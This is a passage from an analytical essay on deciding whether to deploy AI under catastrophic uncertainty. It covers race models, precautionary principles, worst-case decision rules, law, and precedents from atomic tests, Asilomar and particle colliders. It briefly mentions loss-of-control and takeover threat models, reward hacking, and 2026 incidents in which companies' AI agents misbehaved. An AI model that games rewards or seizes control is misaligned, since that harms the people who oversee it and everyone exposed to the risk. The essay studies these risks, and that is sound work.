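The result depends on each rival believing that the other will deploy whatever happens. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason not to start one. He also discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the two sides choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first. In the example above, a rival who trusted the other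 to hold back would compare −42.5 with 0, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect its decision.

Inspections could help create that trust. Tan thinks they would slow the race while both sides were far from AGI, but might speed it up near the end, when the slower side could see that it was about to lose. He therefore wants to combine inspections with a promise to share the prize, since an equal split would remove the reason to go first. He also suggests requiring developers to post a deposit that they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from a catastrophe to correct the incentive completely. He admits that nobody could post enough to match global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe launches.

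These measures need an authority that can enforce them. Kapelko proposes a voluntary alternative, in which a broker helps AI companies share computing power and data, charges them a fee, and spends the money on alignment research. This plan would work only if that research didn't also make AI more capable, because otherwise each deal might speed up the race by more than it improved safety.

Tan doubts that a smaller AI disaster would frighten everyone into slowing down, as some people expect. If the disaster persuades both sides that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, the change cancels out as before. It might also persuade them that their systems are less likely to be safe. In the example, if they lowered the probability of safety from 95% to 50%, going first would still be better by 3, and they would stop racing only if the probability fell below 20%. If each side blamed the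 disaster on the other's carelessness, they might speed up. Tan thinks such a warning would help only if it led governments to change the incentives, for example through liability or prize-sharing.

The pauses of 2026 are some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of this model. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after their agents misbehaved, even though they had rivals and no catastrophe had happened. But a company loses much less by stopping some work for a few weeks than by giving up the lead, so the pauses don't show what either company would do if it expected to lose the race by waiting.

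## Precautionary principles and decisions without agreed probabilities

All these models of delay need a probability of catastrophe, and people disagree too much to settle on one. A developer who thinks the risk is between 0.1% and 5% can't use the threshold of about 1% to decide whether to delay, because it falls within her range.

Environmental policymakers have long faced decisions like this. By the time scientists had proved that asbestos causes lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea agreed to control pollutants under a precautionary principle. Turner and Hartzell call this the principle's first major appearance in an international treaty (*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, 2004).

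### Rio and Wingspread

Two later texts became the standard examples. The first is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted. The second is a stricter version that 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998).

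| | Rio | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects not fully established |
| Response | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures, after examining all the alternatives, including doing nothing |
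| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever wants to go ahead |

The Rio version rules out only scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. If it applied to AI, a government could not use the lack of proof of danger as a reason not to regulate, but it could still refuse because regulation would cost too much. Turner and Hartzell point out that people who take no precautions at all still comply with it, as long as they don't cite scientific uncertainty as their reason.

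The Wingspread version requires action and makes the developer responsible for showing that a system is safe. Critics have objected that nobody can prove anything completely safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats this as a misreading, since the developer would only have to show safety to some agreed standard. The choice of standard matters a great deal for a catastrophe hypothesis. If the standard is decisive proof and nobody can get it before harm occurs, developers could never deploy if they had to prove safety, and governments could never intervene if they had to prove danger.

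The burden of proof also affects how hard people look for evidence. If a company may sell a product until someone proves it dangerous, it has a reason not to investigate. Requiring the company to show safety first gives it a reason to pay for research. The encyclopedia describes Alessandra Arcuri's proposal to divide the burden, so that people who want regulation would provide some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and people who want approval would provide information about what they plan to do.

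### One name, many principles

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson identified three parts that every precautionary principle has. The damage condition describes the harm, the knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about whether an activity causes it, and the remedy specifies what they should then do. Turner and Hartzell use his scheme to show how much the Wingspread version leaves open.

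A precautionary principle specifies the damage to prevent, the knowledge required before acting, and the remedy. For AI, the damage might be any injury, a disaster that kills thousands, or a permanent loss of human control. The required knowledge might be that nobody can exclude the harm, that scientists can describe a credible way for it to happen, or that it is more likely than not. The remedy might be further research, compulsory safeguards or a ban. These options alone give 27 different principles. The mildest would require governments to fund research once a permanent loss of control looked more likely than not, while the strictest would require them to ban any system that might conceivably injure someone. A person can consistently support one of these principles and reject the other.

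Turner and Hartzell also distinguish four kinds of precautionary measure. People can abstain from the activity, make the harm less likely, reduce its size, or prepare to repair the damage afterwards. If a company sells a faulty hiring program, it can compensate the people who lost jobs. Nobody could repair the damage after an irreversible loss of control, so a precaution against that has to work beforehand.

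Some writers doubt that anyone can make the precautionary principle precise enough to guide decisions without making it implausible. Others reply that a principle is not a rule. For example, "protect public health" doesn't specify how much chlorine a city should put in its water, but officials can use it when they write rules that do. This is a fair defence of the principle as a starting point, though a developer planning to launch an AI system needs a specific rule.

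### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option. These versions require regulation whenever something might threaten health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. But regulation can threaten those things too. Banning nuclear power might lead people to burn more coal, which causes deaths from air pollution. In 2021 several European countries suspended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine as a precaution after early reports of rare blood clots in 25 of about 20 million people. Other countries replied that delaying vaccination would kill more people than the clots.

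The same objection applies to precaution about AI. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, asks whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay major improvements in millions of lives. It might do both, and a strong precautionary principle would then forbid slowing down as well as carrying on.

Sunstein thinks weak versions fail for a different reason. The Rio version holds only that uncertainty is not a good excuse for inaction, and he says everyone already accepts that. The encyclopedia disputes this, citing many cases in which people used a lack of proof to argue against regulation. People also argue this way against regulating AI.

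Sunstein's objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle depends on treating every risk as a reason for precaution. But most versions cover only severe harm, and the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Sunstein supports a narrower principle for catastrophes.

Daniel Steel has offered the most detailed reply. His main principle is that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. To turn this into a usable rule, people specify the harm, the knowledge and the precaution, as in Manson's scheme, and then adjust them to be proportionate. Steel's proportionality has two parts:

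- Consistency: the rule that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the consistency test, people should choose the least costly.

Steel advises choosing a safety target first, and then the least demanding standard of evidence that gives a consistent rule. Suppose a government's target is to avoid a permanent loss of human control over AI. A rule banning anything that could lead to such a loss would also forbid a pause by one country, since the pause could hand the lead to a more careless developer who then loses control. So the government raises its standard and requires a credible mechanism with some evidence behind it before banning anything.

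A pause by one country may still fail Steel's consistency test, because Tan's model of a race between rivals describes a fairly credible way for it to backfire. A pause that all the leading developers join, with inspections, is easier to defend. The test can therefore rule out some precautions without ruling out all of them. If a six-month pause and a permanent ban would both meet the target, efficiency then favours the pause.

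The choice of policy depends heavily on the target, though. If the government wants to avoid mass death from any cause, it also has to consider the people who would die of diseases that AI might have cured, so the same evidence could support a different policy. Steel's method helps people apply a target consistently, but they still have to argue about which target to choose.

Steel also uses history to argue that governments usually err by acting too late. In supposed cases of excessive precaution, he found that governments had often imposed no regulation. When they had, it was mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. He blames politics for the delays, because the gains from going ahead often come soon and to influential people, while the harms are uncertain or distant. AI companies are a good example of such beneficiaries.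 But a long pause in AI would sacrifice much more than a warning label does, so Steel's cases are better evidence for modest precautions than for drastic ones.

### Peterson's impossibility theorems

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Martin Peterson (2006) proved two theorems showing that certain precautionary principles are logically inconsistent with conditions he thinks any reasonable decision rule should satisfy.

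The simpler theorem concerns a principle with two clauses. If one act is more likely than another to be fatal, people should prefer the other. If both are equally likely to be fatal, people should be indifferent between them. Suppose two AI systems each have a 1% chance of killing everyone. If they don't, the first will probably cure malaria and the second probably won't. Under this principle the two are equally good. But Peterson also requires that, all else equal, an act is better when its bad outcomes are less likely. Failing to cure malaria is a bad outcome, so the first system is better, which contradicts the principle.

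Defenders of precaution can avoid this result by dropping the second clause. They would compare the risks of catastrophe first and use other benefits to break ties. Stewart accepts that they might do so.

Peterson's other theorem is harder to avoid. In this version, people should prefer the act that is less likely to be fatal only if three conditions hold:

1. The fatal outcomes of the two acts are equally bad.
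2. Neither is so unlikely that people can neglect it.
3. One act is sufficiently more likely than the other to be fatal.

Peterson shows that even this principle conflicts with a set of assumptions about rational choice. Two are that people can rank all their options and that one act is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. The disputed assumption is the Archimedean condition, under which some reduction in an act's risk of a fatal outcome would exactly compensate for a greater chance of a mediocre outcome instead of a good one.

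Suppose a developer can release a full system with a 3% risk of catastrophe, or a restricted one with a 1% risk and fewer benefits. If the lost benefits exactly offset the lower risk, the two are equally good. But if 3% counts as sufficiently more than 1%, the developer should prefer the restricted system under the precautionary principle, which contradicts the judgment that the two are equally good.

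Alan Randall replies that Peterson assumes people can list every outcome, rank them all and compare their likelihoods, whereas the precautionary principle is meant for situations in which they can't. Boyer-Kassem (2017) argues in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* that the proof fails, mainly because someone who thinks no benefit can make up for a catastrophe has no reason to accept the Archimedean condition. Steel adds that any judgment of how much extra risk would exactly offset a given benefit is arbitrary.

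Stewart shows that the conflict arises even without most of these assumptions. People may be unable to compare some probabilities or values, and benefits need not exactly offset risks. The conflict requires only one pair of options like the developer's, with the same possible outcomes and none of them negligible, where choosing the clearly more dangerous option is acceptable. A defender of the principle therefore has to claim that choosing the more dangerous option in such a pair is never acceptable.

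Simon Caney argues that climate policy should not gamble with people's basic rights when a safer policy would violate nobody's, however unlikely the violation. The gamble would also mostly benefit people other than those it would harm. An AI developer who exposes everyone to a risk of death for her own profit takes a similar gamble. But if a safe AI would save millions of lives, refusing it also affects people's most basic interests. Almost nobody would give up that many lives to lower the risk of catastrophe from 3% to 2.5%, so I expect most defenders of precaution would allow some trade-offs when they consider specific cases.

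### Choosing by the worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, so people who can't agree on any can still use it. In the worked example, the worst outcome of deploying is −1,000 and the worst outcome of not deploying is 0, so under maximin the developer should not deploy.

Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. The encyclopedia gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires taking the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. That would be absurd if you knew the better outcome was 99% likely.

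Stephen Gardiner (2006) therefore limited maximin to decisions that meet four conditions, most of which he took from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. People can't know the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

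Buying insurance fits these conditions well. You don't know whether your house will burn down, you won't much miss the premium, and losing the house without insurance would be ruinous. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle captures our intuitions about precaution, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture them better. But Gardiner's conditions are still useful for finding where a case for caution is weak.

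**Insecure probabilities.** Estimates for AI are insecure, as the lasting gap between the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study showed, but people do know something about the probabilities. If a developer's whole range of estimates lies above the threshold, she should refuse even without maximin.

**Little interest in further gains** is the hardest condition for AI to meet. If Irving is right about how much society can still get from existing models, people would lose little by waiting. But someone who shares Bostrom's hopes for much longer lives, or who is dying of a disease that AI might cure, cares a great deal about the gains. Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. That makes the condition easier to meet, but it depends on the same claim about trade-offs that Peterson's critics have to defend.

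**Unacceptable alternatives.** Human extinction is unacceptable by any ordinary standard. But the cautious option also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a ban on AI might not. Suppose that without the new system there is a 2% chance of a pandemic with a value of −1,000, and that a safe system would prevent it. Not deploying then has an expected value of −20, and the threshold probability of catastrophe rises from about 1% to about 3%. Both options have a worst outcome of −1,000, so maximin doesn't favor either. If the pandemic had a value of −1,001, maximin would require the developer to deploy even if she thought the system was 90% likely to be catastrophic.

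**Realistic outcomes.** People disagree about whether loss of control is realistic, and about whether AI would prevent a pandemic that nothing else could. They should hold both claims to the same standard.

These conditions support a temporary hold on one system much more strongly than a permanent ban on advanced AI. A temporary hold gives up fewer benefits, and people can end it if another danger becomes more urgent.

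Minimax regret, a related rule, takes more account of lost benefits. An option's regret in each possible state of the world is how much worse it turns out than the best option available in that state. You choose the option whose maximum regret is smallest. If the developer refuses a safe system, her regret is 10, and if she deploys a catastrophic one, it is 1,000, so under this rule she should refuse. If a safe system were worth 1,500, she should deploy, whereas under maximin she would still refuse. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret for precautionary decisions. Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome.

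Greg Bognar considers Gardiner's principle unnecessary. He would treat unknown possibilities as equally likely and maximise expected value, which he says gives the same answer wherever Gardiner's conditions hold. His method gives the same answer as maximin here, because a 50% chance of catastrophe is far above the threshold. But the chance is 50% only because two possibilities are listed. If the developer lists takeover and misuse as separate catastrophes, it becomes 67%. Hansson calls this kind of mistake, treating real uncertainty like a casino game with known odds, the "tuxedo fallacy".

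### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Maximin ignores everything people know about probabilities. A less extreme version, called Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), uses a range of probabilities. You calculate each option's expected value at every probability in the range, then choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

Suppose the developer thinks the risk is between 0.1% and 5%. She can deploy, refuse, or wait one period for the test, which flags 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. After waiting, she will deploy only if the system passes.

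| Choice | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 5% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 8.99 | −40.50 | −40.50 |
| Refuse now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the test | 6.89 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

(Each value changes in a straight line as the probability rises, so the lowest is always at one end of the range.)

She should refuse to deploy the system if no test is available, but wait for the result if there is one. If the system passed, her range of probabilities would fall to between about 0.01% and 0.6%, and deploying is worthwhile at every probability in that range. Under ordinary maximin she would refuse with or without the test, because even a good test might miss a dangerous system.

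Critics still find this rule too cautious, because the choice depends only on each option's least favourable probability. Suppose there is no test and a safe system is worth 50. Deploying is then worth about +49 at 0.1% and −2.5 at 5%. Under the rule, the developer has to refuse to deploy, even though the expected gain at 0.1% is much larger than the expected loss at 5%.

The rule also gives great influence to whoever sets the top of the range. If an adviser persuades the developer to raise it from 5% to 10%, the lowest value of waiting for the test falls to −3.9, and under the rule she should refuse instead, even though she may have little reason to prefer either figure. Someone who wants to stop a technology could do so by defending one high estimate, without changing anyone's view of the more likely ones.

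One way to soften the rule is to give the lowest value more weight without ignoring the highest. If the developer gives the lowest value two thirds of the weight, deployment scores about +15 for the system worth 50, so she would deploy it. Deployment scores −24 for the original system, worth 10, so she would still refuse. But she now has to justify her choice of two thirds as the weight.

Stewart considers another approach, in which people weigh costs and benefits first and apply caution second. The first step uses a rule that the philosopher Isaac Levi called E-admissibility. An option is acceptable under this rule if it has the highest expected value at some probability in the range. In the table, deploying now is best below about 0.3%, and waiting for the test is best from about 0.3% to 5%. Refusing is never best, so the developer rules it out. She then applies a cautious rule to the other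 two options and waits for the test.

Some philosophers think E-admissibility permits too much on its own. Without the test, it would allow both deploying and refusing, so it would not help the developer choose between them. The cautious second step would then determine the choice, so critics of Γ-maximin can raise the same objections to that step.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for caution, a dislike of unknown probabilities and a tendency to give more weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. It argues that the second is a better foundation for the precautionary principle. If the developer is cautious only because the probabilities are unknown, she should deploy once everyone agrees that the risk is exactly 0.9%, but she might still refuse if she gives extra weight to catastrophe.

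### How credible must the threat be?

Under any of these rules, people first have to decide which threats to consider. Hopster, who writes about precaution and climate uncertainty, finds that scholars on all sides agree that a threat has to be a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy, but disagree about where to draw the line between the two.

The lowest possible standard is that nobody can exclude the harm. Manson called a version that uses this standard the "catastrophe principle", and objected that nobody can exclude a catastrophe resulting from the precaution either. Peterson described a rule that excludes any option with a non-zero chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome. Applied strictly to AI, this rule would exclude both deployment and a ban, and might leave no options.

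A higher standard is scientific credibility. David Resnik defends taking reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. He would judge a hypothesis's plausibility by whether it fits what scientists already know, how much it explains, whether it has precedents or good analogies, and how precise and simple it is. For example, nobody can strictly rule out that an AI could write a sentence that drives every reader permanently insane, but the claim has no known mechanism and no precedent.

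Loss of control does much better because the theory that capable planners gather power supplies a mechanism, and reward hacking and the incidents of 2026 are partial precedents. The hypothesis is weaker on precision, and critics dispute its analogies. It is credible enough to investigate and guard against, but that doesn't make it probable. Resnik stresses that people can find a threat plausible while thinking it almost certain not to happen.

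Regulators can also set the standard of evidence too high. Turner and Hartzell warn that if people require strong evidence before recognising a threat, they can't use the precautionary principle under scientific uncertainty, which is the situation it was meant for. Waiting for an AI to take over a country before regulating to prevent takeovers would be an extreme example of this mistake.

Randall matches the strength of evidence required to the remedy instead of setting a single standard. In his scheme, evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T justifies a remedy more potent than R. Weak evidence of a severe threat might justify monitoring and safety research, while a long ban would require much stronger evidence. He would also accept weaker evidence for remedies that are likely to reveal something about the threat. On his view, governments that think the case for a ban is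 poor could still reasonably require developers to run independent tests and report incidents now.

### Precaution in law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though there is no scientific consensus on how likely AI is to cause it. In their view, the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now extends to existential risks, so uncertainty can't excuse inaction. They also rely on human rights law, which requires states to protect people's right to life.

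If Druzin and colleagues are right, campaigners would not need a new treaty to claim that governments have a duty. They point out that existing laws mostly address narrower problems. For example, the EU's AI Act requires ways to switch off certain systems safely but does not directly address extinction.

Each step is open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact legal content of the precautionary principle. The United States has opposed the word "principle" in international negotiations because it can imply a binding source of law, and the Rio text refers to a precautionary "approach" to protecting the environment. The argument also relies on general agreement that the risk is "non-zero". That is almost the same as saying nobody can rule the risk out, and a duty to regulate every such risk of extinction would have no clear limit. The argument would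 be stronger if it relied on the evidence that loss of control is credible. Even then, a general duty to reduce the risk would not settle whether a state should require testing or ban superintelligence.

The principle has a firmer place in European law. The EU's treaties apply it to the environment, and European courts have extended it to other areas, including public health. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, recognise the principle's importance for large-scale risks that can't yet be fully assessed from the available data. They therefore agree that, when identifying risks, they should consider where AI research and adoption are heading as well as what their present models can do. The code is voluntary and this passage is in its preamble, so it guides how companies read their commitments more than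 it adds a new one.

Some general criticisms of precaution apply directly to AI. John Graham argues that technology improves through trial and error, and that a precautionary principle would disrupt this process. Others add that many inventions that now make people safer exist only because someone took a risk. Interest groups can also exploit the principle. A leading AI company might support safety requirements that its smaller rivals can't afford, and a government might use such requirements to keep out foreign products.

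These are good reasons to reject a principle that covers every possible harm from AI, including faults that a company can fix in the next version. They are weaker objections to a principle that covers only irreversible catastrophes. Critics of that narrower principle have to argue that a catastrophe is too improbable to justify precaution.

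## Earlier cases in which the test could have been the disaster

Scientists have argued several times that a catastrophe was too unlikely to justify stopping their work, when the only decisive test was to go ahead. In the 1940s physicists asked whether an atomic bomb could set the air on fire. In the 1970s biologists asked whether they might start an epidemic by moving genes between species, and around 2000 physicists asked whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Since 2024 biologists have faced a similar question about mirror-image bacteria, which nobody has made yet.

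### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 Edward Teller was working on the idea of a hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic bomb would heat hydrogen until its nuclei fused. He suggested that the same heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each burst of fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

Robert Oppenheimer took the worry seriously enough to travel to Michigan and discuss it with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. But Hans Bethe said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute," according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

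Exploding a small bomb first would not have settled the question, because a fire that starts only above a certain temperature gives no sign below it. The physicists had to rely on theory. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy that the air would lose, mostly as radiation from its electrons:

safety factor = energy lost / energy gained

If the factor is above 1 at every temperature, the air cools faster than it burns and the reaction dies out.

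Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, for example that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide. The factor still stayed above 1. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes its lowest value as "only about 1.6", at more than 100 billion degrees. They weren't worried about such temperatures, according to a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, because only bombs much larger than those under consideration could produce them, and even then the electrons would lose further energy to light.

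Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left open the possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and wrote that more work was desirable because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The probability of disaster was the chance that the physicists had misjudged the energies by more than the safety factor of 1.6, or had left something out, and the factor itself does not measure that chance. Bomb designers made a mistake of this kind in 1954, when they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would stay inert. The bomb exploded with a force of about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so.

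The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the risk had been above about three in a million. Under the threshold formula, that limit implies that the end of the world would be about 330,000 times as bad as the bomb was good. It also leaves almost no room for error in the calculation. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, with a 1% chance of ignition if the calculation was flawed, gives a risk of ten in a million, which is above the limit.

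A small group of physicists judged the risk, and the public heard nothing about it beforehand. Bethe (1946) called people's concern "very well taken" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but the government kept the full report secret until 1973. Before the underwater bomb tests of 1946, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider.

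Caution required only the time of the physicists who did the calculations, since nobody stopped work on the bomb. Stopping would have meant giving up a weapon that they feared Germany might build first. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood analyzed the question more thoroughly and calculated that nobody could ignite the air. Igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains.

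### Gene splicing and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off. By 1973 researchers had found easy ways to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species, and many laboratories wanted to use them.

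Nobody could calculate whether an altered bacterium would spread among people, and the only decisive way to find out was to release one. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that nobody can recall a new form of life after releasing it.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues acknowledged that they were acting on a potential danger that nobody had demonstrated. The moratorium was voluntary, but as far as anyone knows, researchers observed it.

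About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume. They recommended that researchers match precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and researchers would still not attempt the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded.

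Those precautions allowed researchers to look for the danger directly. At NIH, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that easily infects mice, into a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. In a laboratory with the highest level of containment, they gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. The mice did not catch the virus. This was useful evidence because people who feared the technique and people who didn't would have predicted different results. Other studies indicated that the laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them.

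The moratorium delayed a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, and the stricter rules slowed many others for several years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later decided that the alarm had been unjustified, but most of the evidence he could cite by then had not been available in 1974. Other critics objected that the people who wanted to do the experiments had also written the rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the riskier work at Harvard and MIT, and let it resume after a panel of residents examined the issue.

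### The cosmic-ray argument

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999, shortly before it started, some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. If a strangelet could convert the nuclei it touched into more strange matter, it might consume the Earth. Others worried that the collider might create a tiny black hole or make empty space collapse into a state in which nothing familiar could exist. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of such fears, recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but that questions in the media multiplied anyway.

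No laboratory had produced collisions like RHIC's, but they occur naturally when cosmic rays, particles that travel through space at nearly the speed of light, hit other matter. This happens constantly throughout the galaxy, so if such collisions could start a disaster, they should have done so long ago.

The strength of this argument depends on how many collisions nature has already produced. Suppose cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of the collider's whole programme of collisions N times over, without disaster. If each repetition had a probability r of causing disaster, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − r)^N, or about e^(−Nr). With a million repetitions and a risk of three in a million, that is e^(−3), or 5%. Physicists could then be 95% confident that the collider's risk is below 3/N, or three in a million.

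Brookhaven's director asked a committee of physicists to examine the dangers, and they published *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. One of its arguments is that the Moon has survived about five billion years of being hit by cosmic rays, including heavy nuclei. The Moon has no atmosphere to protect it, and its surface contains a lot of iron.

That record is reassuring only if collisions on the Moon are similar enough to those at RHIC. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* examines this assumption. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is almost still, so a strangelet from the collision would move very fast and might break up before the lunar rock stopped it. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet nearly at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) calculated how much difference this could make in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders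 destroy our planet?*. By the traditional argument, the Moon's survival showed only that RHIC's chance of destroying the Earth in five years was at most about one in a thousand.

Physicists got a tighter limit from cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. If these collisions produced strangelets, some would move slowly, and stars would sweep them up. Astronomers would notice if stars were turning into strange matter at any significant rate, and they haven't.

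Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to how physicists had presented these limits. One reassurance was that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If that means at most one disaster in 500 million years, the limit for the planned ten years is one in 50 million. With six billion people alive, this allows up to 120 expected deaths, and few people would approve an ordinary physics experiment on those terms. The committee's own analysis of the Moon gave different limits depending on how strangelets form:

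| Highest risk over ten years | Highest expected number of deaths |
|---|---|
| 2 in 10 billion | about 1 |
| 2 in 100,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk may well have been zero. The committee also had theoretical reasons to think that RHIC would not produce a dangerous strangelet, so Kent's criticism applied to the limits more than to the whole case for safety. But anyone who relied on the limits alone was accepting a surprisingly large possible loss. Kent argued that to be consistent with existing radiation policy, the risk would have to be below about one in a million billion per year, even without counting future generations. He wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk before such an experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in it.

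CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faced similar fears about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In 2008 its safety group reported that cosmic-ray collisions on Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. By the formula above, this evidence alone only limits the risk to about three in 100,000. The comparison was also imperfect because any black hole that a cosmic ray made would probably fly straight through the Earth, while the LHC might make one slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast-moving black holes. Some of these stars are very old, so black holes that could quickly consume a planet cannot be forming in them.

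The laboratories commissioned these reports and decided to go ahead. The reviews took some physicists' time but did not delay either machine for long. Opponents of the LHC sued in Hawaii, and in September 2008 a federal judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether the collider was safe.

### Why our own survival is weak evidence

Another reason the stars are better evidence than the Earth is that we could only find ourselves on a planet that had survived, as Tegmark and Bostrom point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005).

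Suppose there are a million planets like ours, and cosmic rays destroy 99% of them before intelligent life evolves. People on the other 10,000 look back on a history without disaster, just as they would if cosmic rays were harmless. Their history is therefore almost no evidence about which kind of universe they live in (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Observations of distant stars don't have this problem, since we would still be here to notice if some were missing. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) makes the same point about the Earth's record of past catastrophes, which will not include the worst kinds even if they are common elsewhere.

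Tegmark and Bostrom tried to find a limit that avoids this bias. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, observers would mostly live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once per billion years.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* finds a basic error in this argument. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of surviving its first four billion years as one that formed early. The Earth's age is informative only if the same catastrophes would also have prevented late planets from forming. A collapse of empty space might do that, but a strangelet that consumes one planet would not. The criticism does not affect Tegmark and Bostrom's first point, so we should trust the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even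 less than they did.

People also point out that nothing terrible happened after the first bomb test or at the colliders. Philosophers disagree about how far the same bias affects gambles that people took when they were already alive. Even without any bias, a few good outcomes are poor evidence that the risks were low. If the bomb test, the gene-splicing experiments, RHIC and the LHC had each carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving all four would still have been 0.9^4, or about 66%. The gambles were sound only if the people who took them had good reasons at the time.

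### Mirror life

All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror bacterium would have these molecules reversed. Chemists can already make some large mirror proteins, but *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) estimated that making a whole organism was at least a decade away.

Immune systems rely heavily on the shapes of molecules to detect bacteria, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the creatures that eat ordinary bacteria might not eat it. Adamala and colleagues feared that it could spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

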